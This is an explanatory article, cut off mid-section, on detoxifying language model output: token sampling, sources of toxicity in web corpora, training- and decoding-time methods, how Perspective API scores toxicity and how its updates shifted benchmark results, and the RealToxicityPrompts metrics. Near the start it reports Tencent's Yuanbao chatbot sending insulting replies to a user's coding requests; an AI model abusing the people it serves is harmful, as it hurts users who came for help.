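# Detoxification of language model outputs: the methods, the scoring of toxicity, and why results can barely differ

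## Toxic output and the ways to reduce it

Detoxification makes a language model less likely to produce insults, threats, slurs and other abusive text. Researchers call such text toxic, and most of them follow Perspective API, an automatic scoring tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, in defining toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that this definition misses stereotypes that show only across many outputs, and that raters from different cultures will apply it differently.

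Commercial chatbots still occasionally produce toxic text. The Star's *It's HAL out there* (2026) reported that in January 2026 a user of Yuanbao, the chatbot that Tencent builds into WeChat, posted screenshots of insulting replies, two of them within two hours, to ordinary requests for help with code. Tencent apologised and blamed "a low-probability anomaly of the model's output". That description is fairly accurate, because a language model draws its text at random from a probability distribution that includes insults.

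### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, called its logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token i has logit uᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

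where t is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. This is why the same prompt gives different continuations. Two runs soon draw different tokens, every later step depends on what came before, and the texts drift apart.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits 2, 1, 0 and −1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. At temperature 0.1, the first token's probability is above 0.9999, so repeated runs give nearly the same text.

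In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model of that year, produced loops of repetition when they always took the most likely text. Drawing from the full distribution produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of unlikely tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability. Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and draws from that set. With p = 0.9, the setting in many detoxification experiments, the four-token example keeps three tokens (the first two reach only 0.88) and the fourth cannot appear. This removes some abusive words along with other unlikely ones. But where the context makes an abusive word plausible, the word stays in the set, and the rescaling makes it slightly more probable.

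### Why a harmless prompt can draw abuse

Training makes the text in a model's training corpus more probable, and most of that text comes from the web. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) ran Perspective API over GPT-2's training corpus of about eight million documents and found 4.3 percent of them toxic, compared with 2.1 percent in an open-source replica of the corpus. Welbl and colleagues report 0.6 percent for C4, a web corpus that had already been filtered with a list of offensive words.

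Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as toxic. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a GPT-4 model to label three million web pages. They found that 2.1 percent of C4 was harmful, as was 4.1 percent of Common Crawl, the raw archive from which C4 is derived. But their categories of harm include pornography, misinformation, self-harm and illegal activity. Hate and violence, the category closest to toxicity as Perspective defines it, accounts for only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of pages.

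A model can produce toxic text even if only a small share of its training data is toxic. Gehman and colleagues had five models write without a prompt, and the expected highest toxicity score among 100 texts was above 0.5 for every model, on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1. One model, set to write in the style of Wikipedia, did clearly better than the rest. Its advantage mostly vanished when the researchers gave it the openings of sentences from the web to continue, so the prompt matters as well as the corpus. Some prompts led all the models to produce highly toxic text. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves. The innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the first words of a stock phrase, perhaps because such openings often lead to angry speech or a vulgar idiom on the web.

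All five were pretrained models, which only continue text. Chatbots are also trained to follow requests and behave acceptably, which makes abusive output much less likely but does not rule it out.

### Where one can intervene

Developers can intervene earliest in the training data, either by deleting toxic documents before training starts or by rewriting the toxic passages and keeping the rest. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) takes the second approach and reports that a version of GPT-2 trained further on the rewritten corpus produced toxic text for 18 percent of prompts, down from 42 percent.

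The simplest way to detoxify an existing model through further training is to use clean text, which can be synthetic. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of GPT-2 on hate speech, then generated text to which the original model assigns much higher probability than the retrained copy does. Briefly training several larger models on that text made them less toxic too.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and alter how each token is chosen. The crudest method sets the probability of every word on a blocklist to zero, which doesn't prevent abuse written in ordinary words. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), one of the baselines in *IF-GUIDE* (2025), uses a second, smaller model to rate the most likely tokens at each step, then shifts probability towards those rated more likely to lead to non-toxic text.

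Other methods change the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each text) or its weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training). *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers activations during generation using sparse autoencoders, which split the activations into more interpretable parts. Task arithmetic, which Lu and colleagues test as a competing method, edits the weights. It involves training a toxic copy of the model, taking the difference between the copy's weights and the original's, and subtracting a multiple of that difference from the original weights.

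The last opportunity to reduce toxicity is after the model has generated the text. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four continuations and returned the first that a toxicity classifier scored below 0.01. If none did, they returned the one with the lowest score.

A few methods fit none of these places. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents TIDE, which works on the prompt. TIDE adds small random changes to the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, scores the continuations that result, and moves the vectors in the direction that lowers the score. About three rounds usually suffice, and the altered vectors still decode to the same words. TIDE is slower than RAD, taking roughly nine seconds against one. Methods that act during generation generally spare the developer any retraining but take extra time on every text.

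Detoxification also refers to a different task, rewriting a person's toxic message in acceptable language. *Text Detoxification* (2025) has a model rewrite a toxic sentence while keeping its meaning and tone. *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025) gives the example of a customer who complains rudely about a slow delivery. An over-polite rewrite hides the customer's anger, so the service agent misreads the complaint. Detoxifying a language model involves no original message to preserve, although the two tasks overlap when someone rewrites a training corpus.

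### Classifiers and their errors

Testing one model on all the prompts that Gehman and colleagues assembled means judging 2.5 million continuations. That is too many for people to read, so researchers use a classifier, a program trained on human-labelled examples to give any text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. For years they usually used Perspective API, which Hartmann (2026) describes as the de facto standard. Researchers count a text as toxic if its score is above a chosen threshold, nearly always 0.5.

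A false positive is a text that the classifier flags as toxic but human raters do not, and a missed case is a text that raters consider toxic but the classifier does not flag. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also flags more harmless text. Mendu and colleagues measured both errors on 491 web pages labelled by two experts. About one in five of the pages that Perspective API flagged were false positives, and it missed about half of the pages that the experts labelled toxic. The test was hard for a tool trained on short comments, because the pages were long and many of the harms fell outside its definition of toxicity.

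False positives matter most when real toxicity is rare. Suppose ten of 1,000 outputs are toxic, and a classifier flags eight of them along with 1 percent of the harmless outputs, or about ten more. The reported share of toxic outputs is then 1.8 percent. If a perfect method replaced every toxic output with a harmless one, the classifier would still flag about ten texts, so the reported share would fall only to about 1 percent. To lower it further, a method would have to avoid harmless texts that resemble toxic ones.

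### Three numbers called toxicity

Papers use "toxicity" for at least three quantities: the mean score over all outputs, the share of outputs that score above a threshold, and the highest score among several outputs for the same prompt. Here are five invented scores for each of two models, all for continuations of one prompt.

| Model | Five scores | Mean | Share above 0.5 | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
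| A | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.40 |
| B | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.89 | 0.20 | 20% | 0.89 |

Model B is less toxic by the mean, and model A is less toxic by the share and the worst case. If A's two highest scores rose to 0.51 and 0.52, a change few readers would notice in the texts, A's share would rise to 40 percent. B would then be less toxic by both the mean and the share, while A would still have the milder worst case.

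Real methods can also rank differently depending on the measure. Saglam and Kalogerias ran GPT-2 Large three times on each of 1,199 prompts known to draw toxic text, and compared TIDE with DeStein, a method that steers activations. DeStein had the lower mean score, 0.087 against 0.122, and the lower worst score. But it produced at least one text above 0.5 for 6.2 percent of the prompts, compared with only 0.3 percent for TIDE. The likely reason is that TIDE stops as soon as a continuation scores below 0.5, so it is very good at getting texts under that threshold but doesn't try to lower their scores further. TIDE also consults Perspective API while it runs, and the same API then grades the result. When Saglam and Kalogerias graded with a different classifier, TIDE still beat its competitors at comparable fluency.

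Fluency needs its own measure, because a model that answered every prompt with the same polite sentence would score almost nothing for toxicity. The common one is perplexity. A language model, usually a different one from the model under test, reads the text and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. For n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln P(token | earlier tokens) )

If every token had probability one tenth, the perplexity would be 10. Lower values usually mean more fluent text, but Holtzman and colleagues found that repetitive loops have lower perplexity than human writing. In the comparison above, DeStein raised perplexity from the original model's 4.13 to 8.72 and TIDE raised it to 5.53, so DeStein's lower mean came with a larger loss of fluency. Perplexity figures are comparable only when the same model computed them.

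### Two meanings of "baseline"

Detoxification papers measure improvement against a baseline, which can mean either the unmodified model or a competing method. Gehman and colleagues use the word for unmodified GPT-2, while Lu and colleagues use "baseline methods" for competing techniques. Welbl and colleagues list plain GPT-2 and a GPT-2 with a detoxification method applied under the same heading in their results. It is clearer to use "baseline" only for the unmodified model and to call the others competing methods.

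Close scores can mean that a method did little or that two methods worked about equally well. In Saglam and Kalogerias's tests, the unmodified GPT-2 Large had a mean toxicity score of 0.495. SASA, a method that adjusts token probabilities, did almost nothing, with scores between 0.481 and 0.488 depending on its strength setting. RAD at its strongest setting scored 0.102 and DeStein 0.087, so both removed around four fifths of the original score. SASA's poor result may be due more to the test than to the method. The researchers sampled at temperature 0.1, where one token holds nearly all the probability, and found that SASA's adjustments were too small to displace it. SASA's own developers had reported larger gains.

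Many published differences are far smaller than these. Suppose a method lowers a model's score from 0.03 to 0.02. If the score is the share of toxic texts among 1,000 outputs, the improvement is ten texts, few enough for chance or a few false positives to matter. If the score is a mean, the drop may not involve any text that a reader would find abusive. A score that stays at 0.03 could mean either that the method failed or that the unmodified model had almost nothing left to remove.

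## What Perspective API's toxicity score measures, and how it changed

Jigsaw built Perspective API to help websites moderate comments, and detoxification researchers later adopted it. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the idea to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women who had faced Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. The service opened in 2017. A newspaper's software sends it a comment and gets back a score, usually within a tenth of a second. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, free of charge.

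Perspective API suited researchers who had millions of machine-written sentences to score. But Jigsaw trained it on comments that people had posted in online discussions, and Welbl and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's output falls outside the tool's intended use.

### From a definition to a number

To produce training data, Jigsaw paid workers on Crowdflower, a website for small tasks, to rate comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". The workers first took a test on examples with known answers. At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw combined their ratings into one label. The workers also marked whether a comment was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening or an attack on someone's identity, and Jigsaw built separate scores from these marks. Detoxification papers generally use only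 the main toxicity score.

Jigsaw's instructions to the workers did not quite match its published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. The instructions, which Rieder and Skop quote, covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely" to drive a user away. Hartmann and colleagues note that either property was therefore enough. A rude joke that would drive nobody away counts as toxic under the instructions but not under the definition. Hartmann and colleagues also doubt that toxic text reliably drives people away, citing a 2025 experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds.

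The label also depends on who does the rating. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people with experience of harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were, so outsiders cannot trace a particular error back to them.

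A neural network learns from these labels to predict whether a new comment is toxic. An early version only counted words and ignored their order. The version that Gehman and colleagues used in 2020 had an AUC of 0.97 on its test data, which means that it scored a random toxic comment higher than a random non-toxic one 97 percent of the time. By 2022 Jigsaw had moved to a newer multilingual network trained on 38 million records.

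The network's raw output ranks comments well, but it may not match the share of comments that are toxic at that output. Jigsaw therefore converts it using isotonic regression, which sorts labelled comments by raw output and fits a curve that never falls. The curve maps each raw output to the share of comments labelled toxic at that level. If 70 percent of the comments with a raw output around 0.95 are labelled toxic, a new comment with that output gets a score of 0.7. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, write that Jigsaw had not published the full method. They understood its main aim to be keeping 0.8 a useful cutoff for moderators each time the model changed.

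### What a score of 0.7 means

Gehman and colleagues infer from the isotonic regression that the score is a probability of toxicity. On this reading, about seven in ten texts that score 0.7 are toxic. Welbl and colleagues agree, and add that a text that scores 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily worse. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a veiled threat.

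Jigsaw defines the score slightly differently, as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives an example from the company's published training data, where a system might score a comment at 70 percent if seven of ten raters called it toxic. Under this definition, the score is the share of readers who would call a single text toxic, whereas Gehman and colleagues read it as the share of texts with the same score that are toxic.

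Hartmann and colleagues reject these readings and conclude that the score does not correspond to the prevalence of toxic text, its severity, or how far raters agree. They point to Jigsaw's documentation, which they say describes normalisation against a dataset that is half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real collection of text.

Both sides can be right about the procedure. A score can be an accurate probability for a half-toxic dataset and far too high for ordinary text, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let s be the score, and let π be the base rate, meaning the share of toxic texts in the collection under study. The probability P that a text with this score is toxic then follows from

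P / (1 − P) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

The formula assumes that toxic texts in the new collection get the same spread of scores as the toxic texts in Jigsaw's dataset, and that the same holds for harmless texts. It gives these probabilities:

| Score | 50% of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 4% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 27% | 8% |

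If Hartmann and colleagues are right, a score of exactly 0.5, the usual threshold in detoxification research, means only that the text is as likely to be toxic as one picked at random from the collection. The problem also grows as detoxification succeeds, because success lowers π, so a text that scores 0.7 after detoxification is less likely to be toxic than one that scored 0.7 before it.

Vidgen and colleagues tested whether Perspective scores can be read as probabilities. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, then sampled 1,000 of them evenly across the range of Perspective scores. If the scores were probabilities, about 500 of these tweets should have been toxic. Five trained annotators, using Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, each found between 12 and 103 toxic tweets. A tweet with a score of about 0.7 had only about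 a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

By the formula above, a base rate of around 10 percent would produce that gap. But the annotators may also have been less inclined than Jigsaw's workers to call a text toxic, and tweets differ from the comments in the training data. The order of the scores was much more reliable than their size. When a tweet that most annotators called toxic was paired at random with one that they did not, the first had the higher score about 90 percent of the time.

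Measures that average the scores, including the mean score and expected maximum toxicity, depend on the size of each score. Nearly all the low-scoring tweets in this study were harmless, so a drop in the mean from 0.3 to 0.2 could leave the number of toxic texts almost unchanged. Measures that count texts above a threshold depend less on the exact scores, but it is still unclear what the threshold means.

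Vidgen and colleagues recalibrate the scores by having people label a sample of texts from across the score range and fitting a new curve from score to probability. On tweets not used in the fitting, this cut the Brier score, the mean squared gap between predicted probability and actual label, from 0.25 to 0.06. Researchers could do the same in a detoxification experiment, but they would need a separate curve for each method because each changes the mix of texts.

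Gehman and colleagues ran a smaller check that included model outputs, in which three of them judged 100 web documents and 100 texts from GPT-2. Their judgements agreed with Perspective on 88 percent of the web documents but only 80 percent of the GPT-2 texts, and the correlation with its scores fell from 0.83 to 0.65. So Perspective was less accurate on machine-written text, at least in this small sample.

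### Context, length, identity and language

Some of Perspective's errors follow a pattern, which makes them more troublesome than random ones: averaging over more texts does not remove them.

Perspective makes some of these errors because it scores each text by itself. Someone who quotes hate speech to condemn it repeats its words. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* describes a test by academic researchers in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6 to 18.4 percent of such denunciations and recognised just 66 percent of hate speech that contained a slur. When Perspective scores a language model's output, the missing context is often the prompt, and a continuation that agrees with an abusive prompt may contain no abusive words.

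Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. The 20-token continuations common in detoxification experiments fall well within this limit, but a chatbot's reply of several paragraphs exceeds it, and abuse past that point would not affect its score. The limit may also be one reason why Perspective missed about half of the toxic web pages in Mendu and colleagues' test.

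Perspective API's best-known errors were high toxicity scores for harmless comments that mentioned an identity. In Jigsaw's early tests, a man's statement that he is gay scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces the problem to the training data, where most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labeled toxic. Jigsaw listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia text containing them to the training data, assuming that this text was harmless. It added enough that toxic text was no more common among examples with these terms than among other examples. Rieder and Skop find that this works well for the listed terms but does not settle how Jigsaw should choose them. The tool has also tended to overrate the toxicity of African-American English, and a short list of words would not fix that.

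Scores also vary by language. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that a harmless sentence in which a gay man offers to tell his story scored 0.30 in English, 0.71 in German and 0.05 in French. In another test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) scored more than a million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 after machine translation into English. Scores for Italian tweets on the same subject hardly changed after translation, which suggests that the German drop wasn't simply due to translation softening the tweets. A moderator relying on the scores would act on about four times as many tweets in German as in English translation.

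More than a tenth of the German scores also took one of a few exact values, identical to eight decimal places, which suggests a fault inside Perspective's model. Nogara and colleagues could not find the fault from outside. They ruled out umlauts, and two classifiers they trained to predict the repeated scores from the words in a tweet did no better than chance. A researcher who used these scores to compare a German language model with an English one could easily mistake the fault for a difference between the two language models.

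### The same texts with new scores

Jigsaw kept retraining the model, partly to correct errors like these. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all. Users could not choose an older version, and by 2026 the service did not publicly indicate which version had produced a score.

Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how changes to the API affected published results. They rescored old texts with the current API and compared the new scores with the published ones. Since the texts were identical, any difference came from the scoring.

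Gehman and colleagues scored the sentence openings in RealToxicityPrompts before September 2020. When these prompts were rescored by February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. That is a drop of 46 percent, although the paper reporting the new scores gives 49. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The average prompt score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Gehman and colleagues had chosen the original sentences so that 25,000 fell into each quarter of the scale, but after rescoring only 5,228 remained in the top quarter and 48,600 were in the bottom one.

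Much of the change was an improvement, because Jigsaw corrected mistakes that the benchmark had preserved. Pozzobon and colleagues list the prompts whose scores moved furthest, and several of the old scores were plainly wrong. A sentence opening that introduced arthropods as invertebrate animals fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A question about developing an "IoT product" (an internet-connected household device) fell from 0.78 to 0.02. A prompt that mentioned an Indonesian football club fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The club is named after a cement company, and the Indonesian word for cement looks like a sexual term in English. Most of the prompts whose scores rose furthest contained obscene compound words that the older version had scored low.

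Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, so old prompt scores can distort a comparison even if every continuation has a fresh score. Pozzobon and colleagues compared three ways of scoring the five models from Gehman and colleagues' study. When they rescored only the continuations, which is common practice, the models looked less toxic than in the original publication. When they rescored the prompts as well, the models looked more toxic than with only the continuations rescored, particularly on toxic prompts.

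Relabelling prompts can raise average toxicity in both groups even when no continuation has changed. This is likely because the roughly 10,000 prompts that moved were the mildest in the toxic group, so removing them raises that group's average. They still tend to lead to more toxic continuations than an ordinary non-toxic prompt, so adding them to the non-toxic group raises its average too.

The next test was HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford University that ranked 37 language models at the time. HELM kept adding models but left the scores of older ones as they were, so its table mixed results from different versions of the API. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the texts in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. For expected maximum toxicity, 18 values and 21 ranks changed. These four models show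 how the ranks moved for the toxic fraction on toxic prompts, with rank 1 the least toxic:

| Model | Published value | Rescored value | Published rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-curie-001 | 0.107 | 0.090 | 35 | 23 |
| OpenAI text-babbage-001 | 0.104 | 0.095 | 32 | 27 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 31 | 34 |
| Anthropic stanford-online-all-v4-s3 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 26 | 31 |

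The davinci model fell three places because other models passed it, although its own value stayed the same to three decimals. The models were close together, and ranks 26 to 35 in the published table spanned only 0.014. The least toxic models barely moved because they were clearly ahead and their scores had little room to fall.

HELM's procedure also differed from the original benchmark's, as Pozzobon and colleagues explain in an appendix. HELM generated five continuations per prompt instead of 25, with settings that could make all five the same. It counted identical toxic continuations once but still divided by five, so a model that gave the same toxic answer every time would get a toxic fraction of 20 percent on that prompt. HELM also used Perspective's score for the first passage the tool picked out, while the original benchmark used the score for the whole text. HELM figures are therefore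 not comparable with those from detoxification papers, even if they have the same name and date.

### How inherited scores create or hide an improvement

The last part of the study examined detoxification methods. A paper that presents a new method has to compare it with competing methods, and researchers often save time by copying those methods' scores from earlier papers. The 2022 paper on UDDIA, a method that adjusts GPT-2's output during generation, compared its results with those from a 2021 paper on another method, DExperts. Pozzobon and colleagues obtained the texts behind both sets of results and rescored them.

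An update to Perspective API lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2 to 23.6 percent, even though the outputs were the same. That is a large shift by the standards of the field. In Gehman and colleagues' experiments, the crude method of blocking a list of offensive words lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on non-toxic prompts only from 0.51 to 0.48, about a third as much.

Rescoring did not shift every method's scores equally, so it could change the order of the methods. On expected maximum toxicity, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others after rescoring, and a method that trains the model further on non-toxic text looked better. UDDIA's published comparison had probably made it look better than it should have, because its scores came from a more recent version of the API than its competitors' scores.

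Suppose a competing method scored 0.30 in 2021, but the same texts would score 0.22 today. A new method that scores 0.24 today would appear to improve on it by 0.06, although it is slightly worse. API updates can also hide an improvement. Suppose researchers scored their own method at 0.24 last year and score the unmodified model at 0.25 today, after an update. The method appears to do almost nothing, although the unmodified model would have scored 0.33 last year.

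Changes in the API's scoring are one reason two methods can look nearly equal in one paper and far apart in another. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the generated texts with their scores and the date of scoring, and to rescore competing methods' texts when they score their own. If those texts are not available, the old scores can't safely be compared with new ones. For benchmarks that keep growing, they suggest a fixed control set that the maintainers rescore whenever they add a model. A change in the control scores would show that older results need rescoring.

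### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Rescoring all outputs at the same time removes differences between versions of Perspective, but it doesn't solve the problem of using Perspective both to develop a model and to evaluate it. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it alongside other systems, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to study online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued it.

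When a developer filters a model's output and grades it with the same classifier, the result leaves out the toxic texts that the classifier misses. Suppose a model writes 100 toxic texts and the classifier recognises 60 of them. The developer discards every text that the classifier flags, then grades the rest with the same threshold. The reported number of toxic texts is zero, but 40 remain. Filtering the training data has a similar but weaker effect. The model sees less of what the classifier flags, including harmless text flagged by mistake, but still learns from the abuse that the classifier misses. When the same classifier grades the model, neither error makes the model's result worse.

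Welbl and colleagues trained a separate classifier to filter their model's output, so that Perspective would not both select and grade the texts. They did use Perspective to filter the training data, because its scores would most closely match the grading. A separate classifier gives only partial protection against this overlap if it was trained on similar labels. Theirs was trained on Civil Comments, whose toxicity labels Jigsaw had gathered, so it may have made some of the same errors as Perspective.

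Hartmann and colleagues conclude that errors become "invisible at both ends", which fits the mechanism, but their paper does not measure the size of the effect. If a method used Perspective at any stage, a low Perspective score is weaker evidence of low toxicity than a low score from human raters or from a classifier with different training data.

### The closure and the replacements

Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers users no direct help switching to another. After that date, researchers will be unable to rescore old experiments or score a new method's output on the same scale.

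To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 public datasets, including RealToxicityPrompts, between May and August 2026. Their archive holds scores for 5.9 million text snippets, with the date and time of each request because the version number is missing. It identifies the snippets but doesn't include their texts, which users must get from the original releases. Researchers can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same snippets, but it has no Perspective scores for text that a model writes in 2027.

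Several tools could take over the scoring. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, and OpenAI offers a free moderation endpoint, a service that works over the internet much as Perspective did. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, which are language models that developers have trained to classify text as acceptable or not under a written policy. Researchers can also ask a general-purpose language model to act as a judge. The main differences, drawn largely from Hartmann and colleagues' review, are these:

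| Tool | Source of the definition | Can researchers keep the same version? | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | Jigsaw's labels, through three public competitions | Yes, by keeping a copy of the model | Scores profanity as toxic whatever the intent; biased against vulnerable minorities; covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | OpenAI's thirteen fixed categories | Not reliably: the model behind its "latest" label may change | Outsiders cannot inspect the model, so its errors are harder to study |
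| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma | The policy in the user's prompt | Yes for the model; the prompt only if its author publishes it | Different policies can give different verdicts on the same text |
| Language model as judge | The user's prompt | Only with a fixed model and a published prompt and settings | The definition can change with the prompt, and a hosted model can change without notice |

Detoxify comes closest to continuing the old measurements, but for the same reason it offers little independent evidence. If a method improves both Detoxify and Perspective scores, both results may reflect the same patterns in Jigsaw's labels. Guard models let researchers state exactly what they mean by toxicity and can take context into account, but two papers that use the same guard model with different policies are measuring different things. The OpenAI endpoint has a fixed set of categories, but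 it would recreate the problem that Pozzobon and colleagues found, since the model can change while its name stays the same.

None of this shows that the replacements are less accurate than Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues caution that Perspective's failures are better documented partly because Jigsaw published far more about its tool than most companies do. They also cite a 2025 study of hate speech on Twitter in which Perspective performed very poorly but still beat the academic models.

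There is little evidence on how closely the newer tools agree with one another. Hartmann and colleagues judged them from their documentation and ran no tests. The relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 are narrower. Mendu and colleagues compared Perspective with expert labels, while Saglam and Kalogerias checked one large difference between methods with a second classifier, with reassuring results. Neither experiment establishes whether two classifiers would agree on a difference of one or two hundredths.

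For new experiments, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers that researchers have calibrated and can keep unchanged. Calibration matters because a score of 0.5 from one classifier may not mean the same as 0.5 from another. Switching tools can move a model across the threshold, as an update to Perspective did, so researchers need to rescore the unmodified model and every competing method with the new tool.

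## RealToxicityPrompts and the arithmetic of its two metrics

Many detoxification papers take both their prompts and their metrics from RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark that Gehman and colleagues published in 2020. It consists of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A researcher has a language model continue each opening several times and scores the continuations with Perspective API. Two metrics summarise the scores, and both depend heavily on the number of continuations per opening.

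### Half-sentences from the web

The sentences come from the open replica of GPT-2's training corpus, a collection of web pages linked on Reddit. Gehman and colleagues split the pages into sentences, kept those between 64 and 1,024 characters long, and scored each one with Perspective. They then drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the 0-to-1 scale. A plain random sample would have contained very few toxic sentences. After removing non-English text, they split each sentence in half by word count, used the first half as the prompt, and scored the two halves separately. TensorFlow's *real toxicity prompts* lists 99,442 examples in the released dataset. The average prompt is just under 12 tokens long.

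Because the four bands apply to whole sentences, the prompts are less evenly spread. Half of the sentences scored above 0.5, but only 21,744 of the prompts did, and 77,272 scored below. So more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be openings of sentences that Perspective rated toxic as a whole. The abuse usually sits in one half of the sentence, and the scores of the two halves are almost uncorrelated (−0.08). A non-toxic prompt in this benchmark is therefore far more likely to have led to abuse in its original source than an ordinary sentence opening would be. (These counts use the original scores of 2020.)

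Du, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *GLaM*, saw the effect of this sampling when they compared a Google language model's continuations with the original human ones. The human continuations were fairly toxic even after harmless prompts, and became slightly less toxic as the prompts became more toxic. The toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompt, which Du and colleagues attributed to the tendency of language models to repeat phrases from their prompts. The human continuations show how these particular sentences ended, so they are a poor guide to how people normally write.

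To test a model, Gehman and colleagues drew 25 continuations of each prompt, with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and temperature 1. Each continuation ran to at most 20 tokens, and Perspective scored it without the prompt. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts with k continuations each, the two metrics are

expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

toxicity probability = the share of prompts i for which maxⱼ sᵢⱼ ≥ 0.5

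Both metrics look only at the worst continuation of each prompt. The other 24 have no influence on the result.

### Five different models, similar scores

The five models in the original study differed greatly. GPT-1 was trained on books and GPT-2 on web pages. GPT-3 had about 1,400 times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested. CTRL writes in a style set by a code at the start of its input, and Gehman and colleagues ran it once in the style of linked web pages and once in the style of Wikipedia.

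| Model | Expected max. toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Expected max. toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| CTRL, web style | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

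On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity ranges only from 0.49 to 0.58, and four of the five models lie within 0.03 of each other. Scores vary much more across prompts than across models. For any one model, the standard deviation of the maximum score across prompts is about 0.2. GPT-1 stands out a little, perhaps because of its training data. Perspective rated 9.1 percent of a sample of 100,000 sentences from its book corpus as toxic.

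GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL probably score similarly in part because they were trained on overlapping web text. The way the metrics work is another reason.

### Five ways to detoxify GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues applied five detoxification methods to GPT-2. Two train the model further, and three change only how it picks tokens.

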